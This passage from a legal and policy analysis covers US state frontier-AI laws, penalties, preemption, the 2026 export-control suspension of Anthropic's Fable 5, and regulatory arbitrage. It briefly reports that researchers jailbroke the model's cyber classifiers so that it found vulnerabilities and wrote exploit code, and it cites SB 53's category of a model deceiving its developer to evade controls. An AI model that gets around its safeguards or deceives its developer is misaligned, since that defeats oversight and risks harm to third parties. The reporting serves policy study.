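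SB 53's duty to report a "critical safety incident" is narrow. Most incidents count only if someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk has materialized. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in Australia almost six months after SB 53 took effect. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report the breach to California unless the agent also deceived the company in this way.

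### Where the model has to be

*S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that contains the final RAISE Act, limits the act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". This test applies to each model separately, so the act can cover one of a company's models and not another. Suppose a developer in Austin sells one model to New York banks and keeps a second for its own engineers. The act covers the first but not the second, as long as everyone who trains and uses the second is in Texas. If an engineer in the company's Manhattan office starts using the second model, it is arguably operating partly in New York, and the company would have to include it in its risk summaries.

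The Illinois law uses the words "in this State" in its section on registration but not in its sections on frameworks, audits or incidents. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary interprets the whole law as applying when at least part of a developer's activity with a frontier model takes place in Illinois. This is sensible, but a court would have to read that in-state limit into the other sections.

SB 53's definitions and duties are not limited by where the developer or model is. California courts presume that a state statute does not apply to conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly said so. A Texas developer could therefore argue that SB 53 does not cover a model that nobody uses in California. That argument would be of little help to a developer that is based in San Francisco or whose latest model is on sale there.

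### Being listed and being audited

New York's register is the closest AI counterpart to a ship register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the scheme's running costs. The statement gives the company's names, its main address and New York offices, and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported facts change.

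The ownership list could help the state find out who owns or controls a developer, which British ports needed to know about Russian tankers. But nothing on the form concerns safety, and completing it requires no help from engineers.

New York's scheme is registration under the distinction in the first chapter, although its ban on operating without a current statement makes it look like a license. The act does not require anyone to approve a statement, or let the responsible office refuse one because a model is dangerous. The office, which is in New York's Department of Financial Services, must publish a list of the developers that have filed. A ship registry normally requires proof that a ship has passed a survey, but New York requires nothing comparable.

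If a developer does not file, or files false information, the office can hold a hearing and then impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the costs. The act gives the office no express power to shut down an unregistered model, but it leaves the state's other legal remedies in place, including the attorney general's power to ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. A large company would fear such an order much more than the daily penalty, which would total $365,000 over a full year.

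The office can also write rules that require more safety information, which may make the register and related reports more useful. It must review the incident reports developers send. But the act doesn't authorize it to enter a laboratory or test a model, so it depends heavily on what developers disclose.

Illinois has almost the same register, with yearly renewal and the same daily penalty. From 2028, the state will also require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied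 with the framework and disclosure rules, and describes any material deviations.

Suppose a developer's framework promises two weeks of testing before each release to check whether the model can help with biological weapons, but managers cut the testing to three days. The developer's entry in the New York register would not change. An Illinois auditor could compare the test logs with the framework and find the missing days. But the auditor checks compliance with the framework and does not have to decide whether two weeks would have been enough, so a developer with a weak framework can pass.

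The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois forbids either to have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. An auditor who wants next year's contract may still be lenient, and Illinois doesn't rank auditors the way the Paris MoU ranks classification societies. The state's own copy of the report may also have redactions to protect trade secrets or security. Even so, an unfavorable audit gives the attorney general evidence that would otherwise stay inside the company, and skipping the audit is itself a violation.

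### Suing a developer from another state

A state court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant, before it can order a developer to pay. Under the US Constitution, if a company is incorporated or has its headquarters in a state, it can generally be sued there over any matter. In other states, the claim usually has to arise from or relate to the company's own dealings with the state. Illinois could probably sue a Texas developer in Chicago over a missing report on a model the developer sells to Illinois hospitals. Illinois's case would be much weaker if the developer used the model only in Texas.

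In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court considered whether registering to do business could fill this gap. Robert Mallory had worked for the railroad in Ohio and Virginia and later developed cancer, which he blamed on his work. He sued in Pennsylvania, although the company was incorporated and headquartered in Virginia. Norfolk Southern ran more than 2,000 miles of track in Pennsylvania and had registered to do business there. Under Pennsylvania law, a registered company can be sued in the state over any matter, including events elsewhere. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this did not violate the company's right to due process.

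A filing can therefore give a state's courts power over conduct in other states, but only if the state's law gives the filing that effect. Pennsylvania's law does so expressly. New York's highest court held in 2021 that registering to do business there is not consent to lawsuits over unrelated matters, and the Illinois Supreme Court had reached a similar conclusion in 2017. Illinois has since made an exception for some claims about toxic substances. Neither state's AI law provides that filing a disclosure statement is consent to be sued.

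Both states could amend their laws, but the gain would probably be modest. Consent would give New York's courts jurisdiction over the company, but it would not extend the RAISE Act to a model with no connection to New York. It might help more in Illinois, where the law's safety sections do not mention location. An amendment would also carry a constitutional risk, because Justice Samuel Alito, whose vote was needed for the majority in Mallory, suggested that a law like Pennsylvania's might interfere too much with interstate commerce.

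Collecting a penalty should be easier for Illinois than it was for the European regulators that fined Clearview. Courts in other US states must generally enforce an Illinois money judgment. An old exception for penal judgments might cover fines, but a developer's Illinois customers will probably owe it money that a court could seize.

### Rules that change what happens elsewhere

A company that has to obey a state's courts can still object that the state is regulating the whole country. *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes that objection harder to win. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the ban mostly affected farmers who had no vote in California. The farmers argued that the Constitution, which gives Congress power over interstate commerce,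 does not let one state control how people farm in another.

The Supreme Court rejected a general ban on state laws that have practical effects elsewhere. A state may set terms for what companies sell within its borders, even if producers in other states have to change their methods, as long as it does not favor local businesses. So New York can probably require developers, whether based in New York or elsewhere, to publish a safety framework for a model they sell in New York, even if all the training takes place in Texas.

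The comparison is imperfect because a farmer can keep one herd for California and another for everyone else, while a developer is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for New York. If one state demanded costly changes to training, the developer might have to make them for the whole country. The justices disagreed about how to weigh such burdens against a law's local benefits, so a developer could still argue that the burdens are too great. That argument would be weak against a duty to publish documents, since the same documents can largely serve all three states.

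The decision also gives less support to rules for companies with no connection to the state. The Court distinguished the pork law from a law that directly regulates transactions between outsiders. Applying SB 53 to a Texas developer with no customers, staff or servers in California would come much closer to that forbidden kind of regulation.

### What the penalties add up to

A hypothetical developer has $10 billion in annual revenue, its headquarters and data centers in Texas, and customers in all three states. It has never broken these laws before. In 2029 it publishes no framework, releases a model without a transparency report, fails to send a risk summary, hides a critical incident and makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. It also skips the Illinois audit and stays off both registers all year. The example assumes that each court counts each failure once and imposes the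 maximum penalty.

| State | Civil penalties | Register penalty | Total | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 5 × $1 million | None | $5 million | 0.05% |
| New York | $1 million + 4 × $3 million | $365,000 | $13.4 million | 0.13% |
| Illinois | $1 million + 5 × $3 million | $365,000 | $16.4 million | 0.16% |

The total is about $34.7 million, which the developer earns in roughly 30 hours. A company with $600 million in revenue would owe the same amount, nearly 6% of that revenue. Fixed penalties therefore take the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies above the threshold.

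These totals could be higher, because the laws don't limit the number of violations. A court might count four missing quarterly summaries as four violations, or treat the failure to register as another missing document. The developer would also owe any unpaid shares of the registers' costs. But to match the EU's maximum of 3% of revenue, which would be $300 million for this developer, California would have to prove 300 violations, and New York or Illinois would each have to prove 101.

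As a hypothetical, if complying with all three laws cost $20 million a year and the chance of paying the full penalties were one in two, the expected penalty would be about $17 million. A developer that cared only about money would keep its customers in the three states and ignore the rules. A real developer would also worry about how customers and investors would react to a public lawsuit over a hidden incident. For a large company, that publicity may well be a stronger deterrent than the fines.

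### Attempts in Washington to override the laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. The Senate voted 99–1 against one broad preemption proposal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump tried to pressure the states by executive order. He told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order. Such an order can make a state law expensive to keep, but it can't repeal the law.

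In March 2026, the administration then proposed to Congress that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The proposal would have let states keep general laws against fraud and decide where data centers may go. The three safety laws would have been obvious targets, because their frameworks cover how companies train and test models.

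In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would freeze state laws on building AI systems for three years and replace them with federal duties. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that licensed auditors would check large developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so the hypothetical developer's five violations could cost it $5 million a day, as much as California's penalties for the whole year. The draft was considerably tougher than the state laws it would have frozen, although opponents of preemption have good reason to worry about losing those laws. Its audit and transparency rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

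Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte, and might proceed without him. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. For example, if Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, the federal law would override California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require reports within 24 hours. Illinois could probably keep its annual audits unless the federal law required stricter audits.

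California and New York can already accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of their own. Illinois will do so only if the federal standard also requires independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires.

As of December 1, 2026, Congress had not preempted any of the three laws. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, enough to pass a bill in the House but short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a Trump veto.

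## The June 2026 order to Anthropic: what the developer's home state can do

Most American frontier developers have their executives, engineers and bank accounts in the United States, so the federal government can stop them faster than any foreign regulator can. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to cut off foreign users of its two newest models. The government had no federal safety law to rely on, so it used export controls, which normally keep chips and military technology from rival powers.

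### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that seemed to be for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive security work.

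Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way of prompting Fable 5 (a jailbreak) that got around some of its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that officials had asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it had refused.

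The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

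The government did not publish the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that outside lawyers had to guess at its legal basis until Bloomberg printed the letter on June 16.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1. According to Fortune, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

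Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests.

### What counts as an export

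The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as the engineering drawings for a jet engine. If an item needs a license, a company must get one before shipping the item abroad or emailing it to a foreign customer.

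A company can also export technology without sending anything abroad. If it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the rules treat this as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a model's weights are controlled and a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens the file in San Francisco, her employer has exported the weights to Canada. She would not count as a foreign person if she had a green card (US permanent residence). Whether a company counts as a foreign person depends on where it is incorporated, which is the weakest of the ties described in the first chapter.

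The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually writes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also privately tell a single company that it needs a license by sending an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that new regulations normally go through. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Other departments review license applications but do not have to approve these letters. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

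Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a rule that lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

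### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When a customer in Toronto uses Fable 5, she sends a question to Anthropic, which runs the model and returns an answer. She never receives the model itself. The order's legality depends largely on what, if anything, Anthropic has exported to her. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three possibilities: the weights, the answers and access to the running model.

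Model weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have controlled weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025. Since customers never receive the weights, controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who work with them. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

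A model's answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build or use a cyberweapon. But the letter covered the two models as a whole, so it also applied to foreign users with harmless requests, such as a cake recipe. To justify that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep the dangerous answers from foreign users, and the two sides disagreed on that point.

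Access is the hardest to fit into export law. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. In 2016 it added that the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release. The Harvard Law Review essay compares a hosted model to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

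The government could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The essay treats distillation as another laborious kind of reverse engineering, but that may understate the risk, because a rival can gain much of Fable 5's skill without reconstructing its weights.

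In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to restricted technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. The same issue underlies the department's November rule on remote access to chips.

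Even if access is an export, the order went far beyond its stated grounds. The rule on military intelligence concerns a short list of countries, but the order also shut out Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the rule to require a license for every foreign person. Export rules also exempt some widely distributed software, and Anthropic could have argued that Fable 5 qualified.

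No court had ruled on these arguments when the government lifted the controls. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The court may have had nothing left to decide once the controls ended a week later. Anthropic had the most to gain from a ruling, but it complied and negotiated. Courts take months to settle questions like these, and a developer with a new model on sale can't easily wait that long.

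### A voluntary framework and a compulsory letter

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the administration's plan for models with advanced hacking abilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop classified tests of those abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The agencies had until August 1 to set this up, so the framework was not ready when Anthropic released Fable 5.

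Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The letter to Anthropic, which required a license, is still legally compatible with the executive order, because section 3(c) limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Commerce could therefore use export law to impose a license that the order did not authorize.

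The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. The letter made it riskier for developers to decline. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June at the government's request.

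A developer that takes part because it fears such a letter is in nearly the same position as one that needs a license. But it has no published standard to meet, and it can't tell in advance which weaknesses will lead to a ban.

### Complete reach without a safety duty

The order did poorly on duty, the first of the four questions. Before June 12, no general federal law required Anthropic to test Fable 5 or report the jailbreak, although California's SB 53 held the company to its own safety framework. The letter specified whom Anthropic had to cut off but set no safety standard for restoring access. The company did improve a safeguard to get the controls lifted, so the order had more effect than a filing requirement would have. But the gain in safety may have been small. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

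The United States could enforce the order because Anthropic's executives were in the country, and willfully breaking export rules is a crime that can carry up to 20 years in prison. The company shut off users in every country in one evening. By contrast, European regulators seem to have collected nothing from Clearview.

The financial pressure was also much greater than under the state laws. A hypothetical developer earning $20 million a day from two models would lose $360 million in an 18-day suspension, or less if customers switched to its older models. The $360 million is more than ten times what the previous chapter's hypothetical developer owed for ignoring three states' laws.

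The government could check Anthropic's safeguards mainly because the company cooperated. Officials and outside testers had examined Fable 5 before its release, but the government learned of this jailbreak from Amazon's report. Kessler said that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. According to Anthropic, the center later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a recall. The government has not published an evaluation that would settle the question.

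Anthropic had practically no way to escape the order by moving abroad. It could not have moved its staff and servers in an evening, and the government could use export controls to stop a company from taking its model weights out of the country.

### The case for the order and Anthropic's objection

Suspending a safe model would be easier to reverse than leaving a dangerous one running. If the government suspended a safe model, it could restore access a few weeks later, as it did. If it left a dangerous one running, a foreign intelligence agency might use it to break into a power company, and switching the model off afterward would not undo the break-in. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out this view of the order, in which the government stops the possible export first and settles the technical dispute later. Anthropic's own claims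 about Mythos 5 lend this view some support. The company says the model finds and exploits software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards.

But a worldwide suspension also does harm, because defenders lose the tool. William Reinsch, who ran US export controls in the 1990s, describes a longer-term harm in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. Strict controls encourage foreign customers to switch suppliers and foreign countries to develop their own technology, as happened with satellites and encryption. A customer in Germany who lost Fable 5 overnight has a reason to consider a Chinese model next time. Reinsch doesn't think loose controls work either, because the technology then reaches China and Russia.

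Nationality was also a poor test of whether a user was dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have complied by cutting off a foreign cancer researcher while leaving the jailbreak available to an American criminal. The order protected against misuse by Americans only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users.

Anthropic wanted a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for qualified third parties to carry out mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. But the company argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a rule requiring recall over one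 narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but its complaint about process is persuasive however dangerous Fable 5 was. The government and the company were already in a bitter dispute over military use of its models. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge later called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (WNYC, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Officials may have acted purely out of concern about cyberattacks, but outsiders could not tell because the order was a secret letter to one company. With a published standard, they could have asked whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities, should have faced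 the same treatment.

Anthropic has proposed part of such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first because weaker models could do the same. A regulator would still need its own testers, since developers have a reason to score jailbreaks of their own models leniently.

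### Regulating the company instead of the model

The letter named two models, so it would not have covered a successor with the same weakness. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier safety laws should apply to large developers as companies. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. The requirements for such a company are a separate choice, and could range from regular disclosures to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face.

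One reason is that a model's training compute, which the EU and the three US states use as a threshold, is becoming a worse guide to its abilities. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Newer models also perform better when given more time to work on an answer, which adds nothing to training compute. The operations are also hard to count, because a developer might restart a failed training run or use one model to write training data for another, and the law would have to specify whether that work counts.

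Some dangers don't come from any single model. An engineer might sabotage the company's monitoring, or a spy might steal a training method that lets a rival build a powerful model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weak model that knows a lot about them. Each might look tolerable alone, but together they could be dangerous. A law that applies to the company can require it to manage all these risks.

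They compare AI developers to banks, which American law often regulates as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. Fable 5 was more like a bank's product because its safety depended on classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic could change at any time.

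Companies might try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting up, but a law could count affiliates' spending together, as the state laws do with revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier.

One objection to a spending threshold is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. A developer that used distillation to copy a frontier model might spend far less than $1 billion and still release a model that helps with biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for such developers, though they argue that the largest companies would still need rules of their own. A spending threshold is therefore a sensible way to decide which developers get the closest supervision, but a poor reason to exempt the rest from a duty such as reporting serious incidents.

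A spending threshold also does not determine which country should regulate the company, since a developer in Paris or Hangzhou could spend $1 billion too. The United States could enforce such a law most easily against developers whose people and computers are in the country, and only while they stay there.

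## Whether a developer could move to a more permissive state

A developer that dislikes its home state's rules could look for a state with lighter ones, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. Shipowners do this when they pick an open registry with few requirements. Nussbaum (2023), a security scholar at the University at Albany, gave an early warning in *Offshore* that AI companies would do the same, and compared the danger to offshore finance, in which lawyers spread one person's wealth across so many countries that governments struggle to follow it.

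He imagined a firm that sells election propaganda written by a model without safeguards, which its home country might forbid. A holding company in Bermuda therefore licenses the model from an Irish firm and runs it on servers it leases in Brazil. The training data comes from a country with weak privacy laws, and the profits go to a shell company in Guernsey.

Two governments could still act against this arrangement. The customer is a political party in a neighboring country, and that country can punish it for buying the propaganda. The government of the country where the people who run the firm live could also prosecute them, if its law applies to whoever controls the holding company. But both governments would first have to find out who was behind the propaganda, and the chain of companies would make that much harder.

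Nussbaum also argued that if owners can evade national rules with huge, easily tracked ships, evading them with software should be even easier. This is probably true of software that runs on modest hardware. But a frontier developer needs skilled researchers, many chips and the electricity to run them, which few countries can supply. Nussbaum noted that the most effective models belonged to large firms with much to lose, and he expected more abuse once smaller organizations had capable models.

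### Adapting, evading or leaving

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, two legal scholars and a computer scientist, model regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies can adapt their products to the rules or evade them. The government can then tolerate the evasion or enforce its law harder, perhaps against conduct abroad. A company can also withdraw from the market. Companies are more likely to comply if evasion would cost them more, or if they fear stricter rules later.

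Governments also compete for investment, and companies exploit this to get better terms. Lancieri and colleagues thought that President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several Biden-era safety measures, might lead companies to move to the United States. But most frontier developers were already there, and the country had no general federal safety law, so they had little reason to move for lighter rules. Their situation differs from the one that people who fear flags of convenience usually imagine, in which a company leaves a large, strict country for a small, lax one.

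Some people think this competition is healthy. Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, an essay first published in July 2025, recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as "flags of convenience" for AI startups. It argues that governments, like hamburger chains, do better when their customers can go elsewhere, and that regulation tends to protect established companies. Danny Tobey, a lawyer at DLA Piper, supports well-targeted rules but thinks heavy regulation in one place pushes investment to another.

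Competition between states can improve regulation, because a government that might lose developers has a reason to drop expensive rules that protect nobody. But a developer that chooses a lax state keeps the savings, while a hospital abroad may suffer a resulting cyberattack. Panama had a commercial reason to clean up its ship register only because port inspections made it expensive to sail under a flag with a poor record. Estonia is also an odd choice for a company trying to avoid AI rules, because it is in the European Union, where the AI Act applies.

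### Four different moves

A company can move its incorporation, its seat or its servers, or it can leave a market. Each move ends different duties.

| Move | What it could end | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing incorporation | The old state's company law, and lawsuits there based only on incorporation | Nearly all safety duties |
| Moving the seat | The old state's direct power over executives, staff and records | Rules in every market, and controls on chips |
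| Moving servers | Inspection and shutdown by the old host state | Rules based on the seat or on sales |
| Leaving a market | Duties that depend on sale or use there | Rules in the home state and in other markets |

If a San Francisco developer reincorporates from Delaware to Bermuda, California can still sue it over any matter because its headquarters is in the state, and the AI Act still applies to every model it supplies in Europe. The move could even leave the developer more restricted, because US export rules may treat a company incorporated abroad as a foreign person, so Americans might need a license to share controlled technology with it.

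Moving the headquarters to Toronto would achieve more. American officials could no longer enter the head office, and California could no longer sue the company over matters unrelated to the state. But New York's RAISE Act would still cover a model that operates partly in New York, and Europe's rules would apply as before.

If the developer instead moved only its servers, say to Brazil, its executives in San Francisco would still have to obey American orders about those servers. Microsoft's European customers have reason to worry about a similar order from Washington, even though the data centers are in Europe, because Microsoft's seat is in the United States. To reassure them, Microsoft promised in April 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European data center operations, according to Fortune (2025). It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland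 and give European partners the right to use them if necessary, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says it'll protect EU cloud customers from shutdown demands*.

Moving servers can still help a company avoid particular rules. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, study "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They point out that it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU, so a developer might train elsewhere to weaken its copyright duties. But courts may consider more than where the servers are. When Google argued that Illinois's biometric privacy law did not cover processing on remote servers, a court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken and uploaded the photographs in Illinois.

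Leaving a market ends the duties that depend on selling there, but the company loses the revenue. Yew and colleagues describe ways to keep some of that revenue. For example, a company could run a hiring system outside Europe, have an employee there read its recommendations, and send only the employee's decision to a European client. The company could then argue that nobody in Europe had used the system's output. This argument looks weak if the employee approves whatever the system recommends. The AI Act is also meant to cover output intended for use in the EU, according to its introductory text.

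### What companies have threatened and done

Companies have threatened to leave both markets and states. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, wrote that California's SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill the next month, though he had other reasons and the bill had other opponents.

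Some companies have left markets or stayed out of them. Lancieri and colleagues cite Google and Meta, which pulled out of China rather than accept its censorship, and Meta and Apple, which delayed or avoided launching AI models in Europe. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 during a dispute with the privacy regulator, but restored it within weeks. Withdrawing an online service is fairly easy to reverse. No leading American developer appears to have moved its seat abroad to escape safety rules.

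Much more computing power is going abroad. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) describes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The cluster will be part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. CityNews' *Provinces waiting to see if Trump follows through* (2026) reports that Meta is building a one-gigawatt data center near Edmonton, and Anthropic has signed a 20-year lease for a planned data center in Nova Scotia. According to The New Republic, data center capacity in Mexico rose 142% between 2024 and 2026.

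These projects are poor evidence that developers are moving abroad to avoid safety laws. Companies build abroad for cheap land and electricity and to be close to users. Some governments also require companies to store citizens' data locally. Opposition at home over electricity bills and water gives companies another reason to build elsewhere. In the summer of 2026, the governors of New York and Texas both announced moratoriums on new data centers. A company that builds in Querétaro for these reasons may still run the data center from California.

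### Why a frontier company probably can't leave the United States

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* sets out a detailed argument against the fear of a sudden departure. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published it in 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had given companies a new reason to want to leave. It considers a company that wants to end the US government's power over it. The argument has four premises:

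1. The company would have to take its chips, money, staff and technology abroad, or do without them.
2. The president can block most of this under existing laws, without asking Congress.
3. The company could neither leave secretly nor keep up with its rivals after abandoning what it has in the United States.
4. The government would want to stop it.

If these premises hold, a frontier company's threats to leave the country are mostly empty.

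The chips are probably the hardest thing to move. Taking them abroad counts as an export even if the company keeps them, so the U.S. government can refuse permission. Redwood estimates that a frontier company would have to move millions of chips, while smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. One reader of the essay pointed out that the company could instead move its headquarters to Europe and rent data centers in the United States. But the government could then order the American cloud provider to cut it off.

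A better objection is that chips go out of date. After two or three years, the location of today's chips will matter less than where companies install new ones, and Nvidia relies mostly on factories outside the United States. Redwood expects the US government to threaten the chipmakers, which depend on American equipment and software. This would probably work for now, but it would give other countries a reason to develop their own equipment.

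The company would also need money. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions with a foreign interest if he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood thinks losing control of frontier AI would qualify, since governments have interpreted the phrase broadly. Any bank that wants to do business in the United States would then have to refuse the company. One reader thought money alone proved Redwood's point, citing Crunchbase figures for 2025 venture investment of $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe. European investors would struggle to replace the funding the company lost.

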